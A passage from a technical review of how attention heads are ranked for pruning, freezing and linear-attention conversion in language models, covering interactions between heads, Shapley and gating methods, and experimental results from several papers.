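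Bair and colleagues conclude that they don't need to model interactions. That is plausible for their purpose, because two heads alone account for a 35-point fall in math performance and so stand out clearly. Pruning requires finer distinctions between heads. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pruned heads in groups of three layers of the same model, and kept more accuracy on history questions by accounting for interactions than by using an additive regression. They estimated that interactions were more important in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer can't receive each other's output, so these interactions must come from how later components, or the accuracy measure, combine their effects.

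### Averaging over many subsets

Another remedy is to score each head in many partly pruned models and take the average. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this systematically. Imagine adding the heads to an empty model in some order $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the heads that come before $h$. Averaging $h$'s contribution over the set $P$ of all possible orders gives

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{\pi \in P} \left[ v(S_\pi \cup \{h\}) - v(S_\pi) \right]$$

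In the first example, if C doesn't interact with B either, C gets a value of 10. A and B each get 30, because each contributes 59 when it comes before the other and 1 when it comes after, and each order occurs half the time. Someone removing the two heads with the lowest values will now correctly choose C and either A or B. But someone removing only one head will choose C and lose 10 points, when removing A or B would lose only 1.

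In the second example, D and E have Shapley values of 15 each, while F and G have 20 each. Removing the heads with the lowest values therefore gives the best pair, D and E, but not the best single head, which is F or G. No fixed order could give both, because the best single head is not in the best pair. Even if every measurement is exact, a ranking may need to change with the number of heads the engineer plans to remove.

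Exact Shapley values for $n$ heads require $2^n$ evaluations, a 135-digit number for 448 heads. To find heads that harm a multilingual model's performance in particular languages, Held and Yang (2022) estimated these values in *Shapley Head Pruning* by removing heads in random orders. A hundred full orders of 448 heads would take about 44,800 evaluations. To reduce that number, they stopped each order once fewer than half the heads remained. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same cutoff. Such scores describe heads in a mostly intact model, so they could mislead an engineer who plans to keep only a quarter of the heads. Held and Yang also stopped sampling a head once they were confident that it was not harmful. This finds harmful heads with fewer evaluations but leaves the ranking of the useful ones less certain.

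### Learning which heads to keep

A third approach adjusts all the heads at once. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They freeze the model's weights and train all the gates together to make the correct text more likely. Starting from that result, they train the gates twice more, once with a slight push toward 1 and once toward 0. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays high despite the push toward 0, "interfering" if its gate stays low despite the push toward 1, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the push. Training takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

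With a redundant pair such as A and B, the push toward 0 should close one gate and leave the other open, and chance may determine which. A single run could therefore make one of the two look irrelevant, but repeated runs would show that either can be needed.

Nam and colleagues trained gates ten times for each of four Llama 3 models on tasks in syntax, common sense and math. Overall, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but far fewer were consistently so. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads were facilitating in at least one syntax run and only 1.4% in all ten. For math, these figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can help or interfere depending on which other heads are active.

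The contrast between "at least one run" and "all ten" makes roles look less stable than they are. A head with a 90% chance of being facilitating in each run would be facilitating in all ten only 35% of the time, and a head with a 10% chance would be facilitating at least once 65% of the time. Some of the variation may come from how the gates were trained rather than from interactions between heads. The proportions of the three roles were very similar across the four models, which suggests that a task needs a similar share of heads in each model but doesn't show that any particular head has a fixed role.

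### How strong are the interactions?

GPT-2 small contains a real counterpart of the A and B example. Gong and colleagues compared joint losses with the sums of single losses on the Mary-and-John prompts, measured in logits:

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three Name Mover Heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

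Within each group, the single-head losses nearly add up to the group's loss, so testing either group alone would not reveal the interaction between them. That interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits, more than the sum of all eleven single losses. Losses were approximately additive for random sets of eleven heads, so strong interactions may be limited to particular groups of heads.

The same circuit also has pairs that resemble D and E. The four heads that feed the Name Mover Heads' queries depend on nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four with each of the nine and found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs, ranging from almost zero to −0.50 logits. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads from the circuit and likewise reports that cooperation was strongest between induction heads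 and these four later heads.

Interactions between heads can even reverse the sign of a group's effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 118 heads outside the circuit, the model's preference for the right name fell by 1.44 logits. But when they had already replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, replacing the other 118 raised the preference by 1.08 logits. Replacing all 144 therefore lowered the preference by 3.68 logits, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26.

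Each head was scored twice by patching, to test how much the whole ranking depends on the state of the other heads. The first score came from replacing the head's output in a normal run, and the second from restoring it in a run on a prompt with three unrelated names. Head 9.9, a Name Mover Head, ranked twelfth by the first score (0.29 logits) and first by the second (2.58). Over all heads, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Part of the difference between the rankings comes from the prompts, because heads that detect a repeated name have nothing to detect when all three names differ.

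The correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names, and was 0.996 on a different task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a head and the rest of the model must be small if the two prompts produce similar activations, and that it is zero if the later layers respond linearly. Rankings from closely matched prompts may therefore agree with each other but still fail under pruning, which removes a head's entire output.

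*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence for weak interactions, from three Pythia models on two tasks. Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers labeled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model must label a fifth pair. Wang identified "writers", heads that support the correct label, and "cancellers", heads that oppose it. Zero-ablating the writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 to 0.99. Ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.13 to 0.29. In all six combinations of model and task, the effect of ablating both groups was within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects. In the smallest model, on one task, the separate effects were −0.25 and +0.29, and the effect of ablating both groups was almost exactly zero.

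The match is less close in relative terms. On the other task, the separate effects in the same model predicted a fall of 0.23, but the actual fall was 0.14. The largest gap was also wider under mean ablation, where one predicted fall was 0.17 and the actual fall was 0.34. The test also compares two groups of heads with opposite effects, not single heads, so heads within either group may still be redundant. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), suggests that additivity depends on the behavior too. For one type of sycophancy, ablating ten heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of ablating them separately, but for two others it had 1.27 to 1.48 times the summed effect.

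Whether effects add up also depends on how researchers measure performance. In the smallest model in Wang's study, on the task where the predicted fall was 0.23, ablating the writers lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and ablating the cancellers raised it by 3.4. Ablating both raised it by 8.4 points, although the separate effects sum to only 2.6. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label scores highest, so it can show interactions where the underlying effects are additive. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 logits and two heads contribute 1 logit each. Removing one head reduces the lead to 0.5 and the answer is still right, but removing both reduces it to −0.5 and the answer is wrong. The two heads look like A and B when judged by accuracy, although their logit effects add exactly and no other component has compensated for either.

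## How well do head rankings guide pruning and freezing?

Since the first pruning experiments, the effect of removing one head has been a poor guide to how many heads a model can lose. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English-to-French translation model. They first removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, one at a time. Only 8 of these removals made a statistically significant difference to the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, and 4 of those 8 improved it. But when they removed heads from the whole model together, quality fell sharply once about 20% were gone. The limit was about 40% in BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did not retrain either model after removing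 heads.

To choose the heads, they multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, which equals 1 in the normal model, and calculated how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's prediction error) is to that number:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Computing this gradient score for all heads takes one forward and one backward pass over the data. Pruning by this score also produced better models than pruning by the effect of removing each head separately, perhaps because most single removals changed the result too little to measure. It is unclear whether the scores were recomputed during pruning. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, classify the scores as static, while *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* calls the procedure iterative.

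In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads by training the model at the same time. They gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model a gate that could close completely, then continued to train the encoder with a penalty for open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. When Michel and colleagues removed a similar share of encoder self-attention heads without retraining, their model's BLEU fell by about 6 points, to about 30. The two models differ in other ways, but retraining probably explains much of the gap.

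Voita and colleagues let training determine which heads to prune while it adjusted the rest, instead of using a fixed ranking. The last heads to be pruned were mostly those that attend to neighboring words or to words in a particular grammatical relation. This is good evidence that such heads are useful. But the small loss from pruning the other 38 doesn't show that they were doing nothing, because the remaining heads may have taken over some of their work.

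### Light pruning is a weak test

How much a ranking helps depends on how many heads engineers remove. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to choose which heads to remove from BERT. The table shows average scores on eight language tasks. The intact model averaged 86.80.

| Heads removed | Random | Lowest gradient score | Most concentrated attention | Lowest combined score |
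|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.42 | 86.01 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 84.47 | 73.64 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 79.50 | 66.44 | 81.43 |

Removing 10% of heads at random lowers performance by little more than a point, so good results at that level are weak evidence of a ranking's quality. At 50%, pruning by the gradient score does almost 10 points better than random removal but still loses more than 7 points.

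The combined score is Choi and colleagues' own. They noticed that accuracy fell sharply when gradient-based pruning reached certain heads that attend strongly to words such as those expressing sentiment. The gradient score depends on a head's output and doesn't take direct account of how the head spreads its attention. They therefore added attention entropy, $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. After scaling both measures to run from 0 to 1, they calculate

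$$\text{score}_h = \alpha\,\text{gradient}_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\text{entropy}_h)$$

and remove the heads with the lowest scores. This protects concentrated heads, and the table suggests that they need protection, since removing them first was worse than random at 30% and 50%.

The average improvement at 50% pruning comes almost entirely from three of the eight tasks. The largest gain, from 59.48 to 68.52, is on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Choi and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ for each task and pruning level, an advantage that the gradient score alone doesn't have.

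A better formula for scoring heads improves a ranking only if the old formula was the problem. A ranking can also fail because the researcher measured importance on the wrong target, because the ranking predicts damage at the wrong time, or because the heads interact. Re-scoring the heads after each removal addresses interactions, but if the target is wrong, each re-scoring would use the same wrong target.

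### The wrong target

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, so researchers must choose which tokens to use when scoring heads. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this choice with four models on grade-school math problems. Two had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and the other two were ordinary instruction-following models from the Qwen2.5 family. Mishra mean-ablated each head and measured how much the loss rose on either the final answer or the reasoning.

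The final answer is easy to predict because the reasoning has usually stated it already. The average loss on the answer tokens was at most 0.0036 in every model, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 99.6%, so ablating most heads barely changes the prediction. In the two DeepSeek-trained models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance measured on these tokens, leaving the others in nearly arbitrary order. The reasoning-token ranking put the same head first but ordered the rest differently.

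Mishra then pruned each model by both rankings, removing about as many heads as it took to halve accuracy with the reasoning-token ranking.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy lost by scoring the answer instead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-trained, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-trained, 7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
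| Qwen2.5, 7B | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

Scoring the answer clearly gave worse results in the smaller models. For the larger ones, Mishra repeated the test on three samples of problems instead of five, and the results varied too much to show whether the same was true. In the DeepSeek-trained 7B model, scoring the answer was 22.8 points worse on one sample and 18.8 points better on another. Even with the better ranking, removing 12% to 15% of the heads halved accuracy in all four models, so the finding that BERT could lose 40% of its heads clearly doesn't apply to models in general.

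The answer being easy to predict can't be the whole explanation. Mishra also scored heads on the answer after deleting the reasoning from the prompt, which made the answer much harder to predict. In the two smaller models, the resulting ranking still did 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than the one based on reasoning tokens. This is probably because a model relies on different heads when it guesses an answer directly than when it works through the problem.

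Mishra also warns that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, can hide the damage. In the Qwen2.5 7B model, pruning by the answer-token ranking gave lower accuracy but a slightly lower loss on the reasoning, by 0.35. The accuracy difference is uncertain, so this is weak evidence that accuracy and loss conflict. In the DeepSeek-trained 1.5B model, perplexity did show the damage, because the loss was 3.18 higher with the answer-token ranking, which makes perplexity about 24 times as high.

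Mishra checked two existing methods for pruning reasoning models and found that neither scores heads on the final answer after the model's own reasoning. One of them, from *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), uses the median loss over examples instead of the mean, because masking a head occasionally makes the loss jump on a few examples. This steadies the ranking, but it could also rank a head too low if it matters for only a few problems.

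When engineers prune whole layers, they commonly remove those that change the direction of the residual stream least, but these are often poor choices. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that OLMo's layer 16 looks unimportant by this measure, but removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. They attribute this to later layers amplifying a small change. The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on math by about 25% and lowered it on coding by about 6%.

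### Freezing attention patterns during training

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* tests Selective Attention Freezing, a milder change than removing heads. A frozen head applies the same attention weights to every input, but its value and output matrices continue to train. It no longer needs queries, keys or a softmax, so training takes less compute. "Statically" in the title refers to this fixed attention pattern, though the researchers also rank the heads only once.

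They first train a model normally for half of the planned training. They then run it on $N$ sequences of $T$ tokens each and measure how much each head's attention varies:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{(N-1)T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert A_h^{(n)} - \bar{A}_h \rVert^2$$

Here $A_h^{(n)}$ is the head's table of attention weights on sequence $n$, $\bar{A}_h$ is the average table, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between them. Training then resumes with the 25% of heads that have the lowest scores permanently fixed to their average patterns. The average is the fixed pattern closest to the head's real attention in squared error, and $s_h$ estimates the remaining error. The score therefore measures how well a fixed pattern can imitate the head, not how much the model needs the head.

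Storing a full table for each frozen head would take $T^2$ numbers. The researchers instead fit weights that depend only on a token's position $j$ and its distance from the current position $i$:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(\alpha_m + \rho_{i-m})}$$

This takes only $2T$ numbers and changes the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

| Model size | Sequence length | Heads frozen | Rise in perplexity | Training speed after freezing |
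|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 4,096 | 25% | 0.77% | 1.056× |
| 124 million | 4,096 | 50% | 2.49% | 1.119× |
| 1 billion | 8,192 | 25% | 0.51% | 1.068× |
| 1 billion | 8,192 | 50% | 2.03% | 1.167× |

The smaller model's results are averages over three training runs, while the larger model had only one run per setting. Freezing 25% of the larger model's heads saves only about 3% of the total training compute, because each step after freezing takes about 6% less compute and only half of the steps come after freezing.

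The choice of heads makes a clear difference. In a separate set of runs with the small model, freezing the 25% of heads with the lowest variance raised perplexity by 0.66%, while freezing random heads raised it by 1.28%. Both sets had the same number of heads from each layer, and each frozen head used its own average pattern, so the ranking must identify suitable heads within layers as well as suitable layers.

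Most of the chosen heads are in the first four layers, and they spread their attention widely. They place 19% of it on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that heads with concentrated attention are risky to remove.

The ranking was also stable over time. Of the 36 heads that the variance score selected a quarter of the way through training, 30 or 31 were still on the list at the midpoint. About 13 would be there by chance, given how many came from each layer. The rank correlation between the two measurements was about 0.96 over all heads. But no heads were frozen in between, so this stability under ordinary training doesn't show whether the ranking would survive freezing.

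### The wrong time horizon

Engineers who will keep training a model need to know how well it will perform when training ends, and the immediate damage may not predict that. The researchers tested this by comparing variance with a score they call residual cosine. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream just after a head's layer and what the stream would be there if that head were frozen. Unlike variance, it accounts for what the head writes and how much else is in the stream.

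Residual cosine better predicted the immediate harm from freezing a single head. The researchers then used each score to choose 36 heads, froze each set at once halfway through training, and trained both models for another 2,500 steps. The two sets shared 23 heads.

| Score | Rank correlation with one-head cost | Perplexity rise right after freezing 36 heads | Perplexity rise after further training |
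|---|---|---|---|
| Attention variance | 0.723 | 5.09% | 0.67% |
| Residual cosine | 0.810 | 4.14% | 0.79% |

Residual cosine gave the better model at first but the worse one by the end. The final difference is small but larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test text. Each score had only one training run, so a repeat could give a different result.

The researchers suggest that interactions between heads, adaptation during training, or both could explain the discrepancy. The interactions do seem strong. Freezing one low-scoring head degraded performance by an average of 0.058% for variance and 0.033% for residual cosine, so freezing 36 such heads should degrade it by about 2.1% and 1.2% if the effects simply added up. The actual immediate drops were more than twice as large, although the researchers measured them on different text. But interactions alone can't explain the reversal,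 because the immediate drop from freezing all 36 heads already includes them. Residual cosine still did better on that measure, and the order changed during the further training.

This may be because training can adjust what a frozen head writes but can't restore its ability to attend differently to different inputs. Variance measures this ability, while residual cosine also depends on the value and output matrices, which training will change anyway.

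If a model won't be trained further, the immediate increase in perplexity is the right thing to predict. Time to adapt makes a large difference. Freezing 25% of the heads at any point between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised final perplexity by about 0.7%, but freezing them at the end raised it by 8.2%.

### Heads to freeze and heads to remove

Low variance marks heads whose attention pattern can stay fixed, but that doesn't mean the model can do without them. After the same amount of training data, perplexity rose by 0.81% when the researchers removed the 36 low-variance heads and by 0.66% when they froze them.

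Removing heads saves more computation than freezing them. When the models were given the same training time instead of the same data, the pruned model could take more steps, and its perplexity rose by only 0.11%, compared with 0.46% for the frozen one. Pruning can therefore be the better choice when training time is fixed, even though the removed heads are useful.

The gradient score is better than variance for choosing heads to remove. In another experiment with the small model, the researchers trained it normally for 5,000 steps, froze or removed 25% of the heads, and continued training for 2,500 steps. Perplexity rose by about 1.6% when they froze the low-variance heads, 2.0% when they removed those same heads, and 1.3% when they removed the heads with the lowest gradient scores instead. The two lists of 36 heads had about 20 in common, compared with 9 expected by chance. In the 1-billion-parameter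 model, freezing heads by variance worked slightly better than removing them by gradient score, but this comparison is based on a single run.

A memory test suggests that frozen heads can still help with retrieval. The researchers trained the small models to look up values in a list of 8 key-value pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs in a sequence of the same length. The model with frozen heads answered 54.4% correctly, while the ordinary and pruned models scored between 26% and 29%. But the size of this advantage depends on the training history. When heads were frozen at the midpoint of a shorter training run, the model with frozen heads scored 28.3% and the one with ordinary attention scored 23.5%.

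Engineers who switch some heads to linear attention may rank the heads to decide which ones keep softmax attention. The ranking should predict the effect of switching a head to linear attention, not the effect of deleting it.

### One ranking or repeated scoring?

If interactions between heads cause a ranking to fail, recomputing the scores as pruning proceeds should help. Testing this requires comparing the same score with and without recomputing. Guo and Sheridan scored heads by the size of the gradients of their query, key and value matrices, removed the lowest, and recomputed the scores after every removal. In a BERT model that classifies financial news by sentiment, accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08% with about a fifth of the heads left. This was much better than pruning by a static ranking of attention entropy, but the two methods used different scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate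 the effect of recomputing. Guo and Sheridan also found that removing one head changes the gradients in other layers. This shows that scores can go out of date, but not how much updating them improves the pruned model.

Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *From Local to Global*, provide a cleaner comparison between ranking once and updating the ranking during pruning. They pruned attention heads and feed-forward channels together in Llama-2-7B, using a gradient-based score and no retraining. With a single ranking, perplexity was 17.93 after removing 20% of the model and 159.47 after removing 50%. When they made the 50% cut in 32 steps and recomputed the scores at each step, perplexity was about 67. Both versions used the same scoring method, so the improvement must come from updating the scores. Because the cuts included feed-forward channels, the experiment doesn't show how much of the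 gain came from choosing better heads.

The better choice also depends on retraining. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, compared the two approaches on several kinds of network and found that pruning all at once works better for small cuts, while repeated pruning works better for large ones. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) found a crossover near 80% pruning when the total amount of retraining was fixed. Below that level, retraining without interruption may help more than updating the scores. Neither result is specific to attention heads, so the crossover for heads could be at a different level.

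Selective Attention Freezing offers some evidence about heads alone. In one variant, the researchers froze heads in groups, measuring attention again before each group and waiting for the training loss to recover afterwards. With 25% of heads frozen, perplexity rose by 0.86% over three runs, compared with 0.77% when they froze that 25% all at once, a difference well within the variation between runs. At 50%, the two results were almost identical. The variant also changed the timing of freezing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of re-scoring, but it gives no reason to expect a large benefit from re-scoring when half of the training remains.

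Repeated scoring also takes time. Wang, Diao and colleagues needed about two hours for 112 steps, while simpler methods took between 7 and 14 minutes to produce four pruned models. Their procedure yields a usable model at every step, though, so one run can supply several model sizes. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reduces the number of scorings by removing several heads per round, as many as one layer contains. In models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, it treats each group as a single head.

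Part of the re-scoring needs no further runs of the model. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, work out the error that removing a set of heads $R$ causes in the output of their layer. If $h_a$ is the output of head $a$, the expected squared error is

$$E(R) = \sum_{a \in R} Q_{aa} + \sum_{\substack{a,b \in R \\ a \ne b}} Q_{ab}, \qquad Q_{ab} = \mathbb{E}[h_a \cdot h_b]$$

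An ordinary ranking uses the first sum, and the second is the interaction. Suppose two heads each write a vector of length 1. Removing either causes an error of 1. If the vectors point the same way, removing both causes an error of 4, twice the sum of the individual errors. If they point in opposite directions, removing both causes no error.

An engineer can measure every $Q_{ab}$ once in the intact model. Once the heads in $R$ are gone, removing head $a$ as well adds $Q_{aa} + 2\sum_{b \in R} Q_{ab}$ to the error, and updating this sum takes only arithmetic. Xu and colleagues use it to choose heads one at a time. But the calculation compares only heads within one layer and doesn't include the response of later layers, so it would not show that a backup head in a later layer has become necessary.

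## Do heads keep their roles when other attention is replaced by linear attention?

The computation softmax attention needs to read a text grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store keys and values for every token it has read. Linear attention avoids both problems because its state has a fixed size. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often convert a trained transformer instead, keeping softmax attention in some heads or layers and replacing the rest. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng et al., 2026) converted three quarters of the layers in Qwen3-1.7B to linear attention, and the hybrid read a 256,000-token input 2.8 times as fast as the original.

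Converting a model to a linear-attention hybrid disturbs the remaining softmax heads more than light pruning would, because most of the heads around them now compute something different and the whole model then trains further. Engineers usually choose which heads to keep by scoring them in the original model, which works only if those scores predict which heads will matter in the hybrid.

### What linear attention loses

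A softmax head compares its query with each earlier key separately. If we leave out the softmax, the head's output at position $t$ becomes a plain weighted sum, which we can rearrange so that the earlier tokens appear only through one matrix:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The matrix $S_t$ is the state. The head adds each new token's key and value to it and can then discard the token.

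The price is exact lookup. Suppose all keys have length 1 and the head wants the value stored with $k_1$, so its query is $k_1$. It gets

$$S_t\, k_1 = v_1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} (k_j \cdot k_1)\, v_j$$

The sum on the right is interference from all the other tokens. It is guaranteed to be zero only if their keys are orthogonal to $k_1$, and a 64-dimensional space can hold at most 64 mutually orthogonal vectors. If only one other key, $k_2$, overlaps with $k_1$, and their dot product is 0.5, the head returns $v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$. A softmax head whose scores were ten times these dot products would give the second token less than 1% of its attention.

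Newer kinds of linear attention manage the state better. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write several of them in the same notation. Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a number $\gamma_t$ that depends on the current token, so that old information fades. Gated DeltaNet also erases what the state held under the current key before it writes the new value:

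$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

With $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$ and a unit-length key, this gives $S_t k_t = v_t$ exactly, whatever the state held before. Later tokens with overlapping keys can still corrupt the entry, because the state doesn't grow with the text.

### From transformer to hybrid

Most conversions begin by scoring the heads or layers of the original model, the teacher. Engineers keep softmax attention where the scores are highest and install linear attention elsewhere, sometimes reusing the old query, key and value matrices. They then train each new layer to reproduce the output of the teacher's layer from the same input (alignment). Finally, they train the whole hybrid to match the teacher's next-token predictions (distillation), and some continue with ordinary training on long texts.

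Distillation usually trains all the weights, so a retained head's matrices can change as well as its input. Some designs also alter the retained heads deliberately. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes their rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position, and adds a gate to their output. With a fixed choice of heads, removing the encoding and rescaling the queries raised the hybrid's accuracy on a simple retrieval test from 35.33% to 64.73%. These heads still use softmax attention, but their attention scores no longer depend on position in the same way, so they probably don't attend to exactly the same tokens.

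The new heads' outputs can also be large enough to mask those of the old heads. In the last layer of Tan and colleagues' hybrid, the linear heads' outputs were up to 6.2 times as large as those of the softmax heads. The hybrid therefore normalizes each head's output before the layer combines the outputs. In another version, leaving this step out lowered retrieval accuracy from 98.70% to 85.07%.

### Ten heads out of 512

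In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) provide the most direct evidence on roles, because they ablated heads before and after conversion. They had earlier traced much of the gap between transformers and state-space models to a small group of heads called Gather-and-Aggregate heads. Suppose a prompt lists "scallops:50" on one line and later asks for the value of "scallops". A Gather head collects the key and the value at the line break that ends the entry. An Aggregate head then searches the line breaks for the one that matches the question and copies its value.

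Bick and colleagues looked for such heads in Llama-3.2-1B by zero-ablating each of its 512 heads and measuring accuracy on an artificial task of this kind. They kept the heads whose ablation lowered accuracy the most, replaced the others with a version of Mamba-2, and trained the hybrid on 12 billion tokens. The table compares hybrids with different numbers of softmax heads. The percentages are relative to the teacher's average on six tasks that mainly test knowledge and on five that rely more on the context, including the artificial one.

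| Softmax heads kept | Knowledge tasks (% of teacher) | Retrieval-heavy tasks (% of teacher) | Accuracy on the artificial task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 99.3 |
| 40 | 100.8 | 95.4 | 99.4 |
| 512 | 103.0 | 98.2 | 99.4 |

The last row is a control, an ordinary transformer distilled with nothing replaced. Ten heads, or 2% of the total, close most of the gap on retrieval-heavy tasks, and adding more helps little. Ten heads also recovered 96.4% in a Qwen model with 336 heads. The 95% figure is slightly inflated because it includes the task used to select the heads. On the other four tasks, the Llama hybrid with ten heads reaches 92.7% of the teacher's average, compared with 65.5% for the hybrid with none and 97.4% for the control.

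Ranking heads in the intact model thus identified a set that was nearly sufficient for retrieval in a heavily altered one. The other 502 heads may still have had a part in retrieval, since the recurrent heads that replaced them may do some of the same work. Bick and colleagues tested whether the recurrent heads contribute by shrinking their state while keeping 20 softmax heads. Reducing the state size from 64 to 8 lowered the retrieval-heavy score from 95.8% to 90.0% of the teacher's, and reducing it to 4 lowered the score to 81.0%. The softmax heads apparently still depend on the recurrent ones, much as the softmax layers in Zeng and colleagues' hybrids depended on linear layers to build their queries.

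### The same heads before and after

Bick and colleagues then ablated the heads of the 20-head hybrid one at a time. Accuracy on the artificial task fell below 0.7, their threshold for a crucial head, for 11 of the 20 retained heads but only 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. They conclude that retrieval stayed in the retained heads.

The teacher's results don't establish that the other nine heads lost their role. Ablating any one of the teacher's 40 most important heads left accuracy between 0.061 and 0.181. By the 0.7 standard, all 40 would be crucial, including 20 that the hybrid did without. The intact teacher scores 0.993 on the task in the main results, so either each of these heads is almost indispensable or the ablation test was harder. The second seems more likely because the scores level off at about 0.18, but there is no result for the intact teacher on the ablation test to confirm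 this.

Comparing ranks is safer than comparing scores. The retained heads are numbered differently in the hybrid, so we can match individual heads only in layers that kept exactly one. In the other layers, we can compare the ranks of each layer's heads as a group.

| Layer | Ranks in the teacher | Ranks among the 20 softmax heads in the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 17 | 3, 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 11 |
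| 3 | 18 | 13 |
| 4 | 2, 14 | 14, 15 |
| 5 | 10, 15, 16 | 9, 10, 16 |
| 6 | 20 | 19 |
| 7 | 8, 11 | 5, 12 |
| 8 | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 3, 9, 19 | 4, 8, 17 |
| 11 | 12 | 18 |

The rank correlation could be from about 0 to 0.76, depending on how the heads within each layer match up. Some reordering means little, because the teacher's scores from rank 13 to rank 20 differ by only 0.014. The clearest change is in layer 4. Its best head ranked second in the teacher and was well separated from most of the others, but ablating either of the layer's two retained heads leaves the hybrid's accuracy at about 0.80. If this was a Gather head, a recurrent head may have taken over its function, since collecting a key and a value from the same line requires only a short memory. This is a guess, because Bick and colleagues don't label individual heads.

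The recurrent heads also matter more than the count of five suggests. Ablating one of them, in layer 9, reduces accuracy to 0.016, lower than ablating any of 17 of the 20 softmax heads does. Ablating any one of another 15 recurrent heads reduces accuracy to between 0.72 and 0.78, lower than for any of the nine softmax heads above the cutoff. Still, 55% of the retained softmax heads are crucial, compared with only 1% of the recurrent heads. The ablations don't include a task without retrieval, so some of these heads may be crucial to the hybrid in general rather than to retrieval.

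Hybrids that kept whole layers of softmax attention also suggest that the teacher's best heads can be replaced. Bick and colleagues built several with softmax attention in every fourth layer, for a total of 128 softmax heads each. The one that kept layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 reached 98.3% of the teacher's score on retrieval-heavy tasks, although it had lost the teacher's two most important heads and had only four of the top 20. The one that kept layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 had five of the top 20, including the first, but reached only 89.3%. Other heads among the first hybrid's 128 evidently took over the retrieval during training. The teacher's ranking is therefore most useful when the engineer can keep only a few softmax heads.

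### Does the ranking beat chance?

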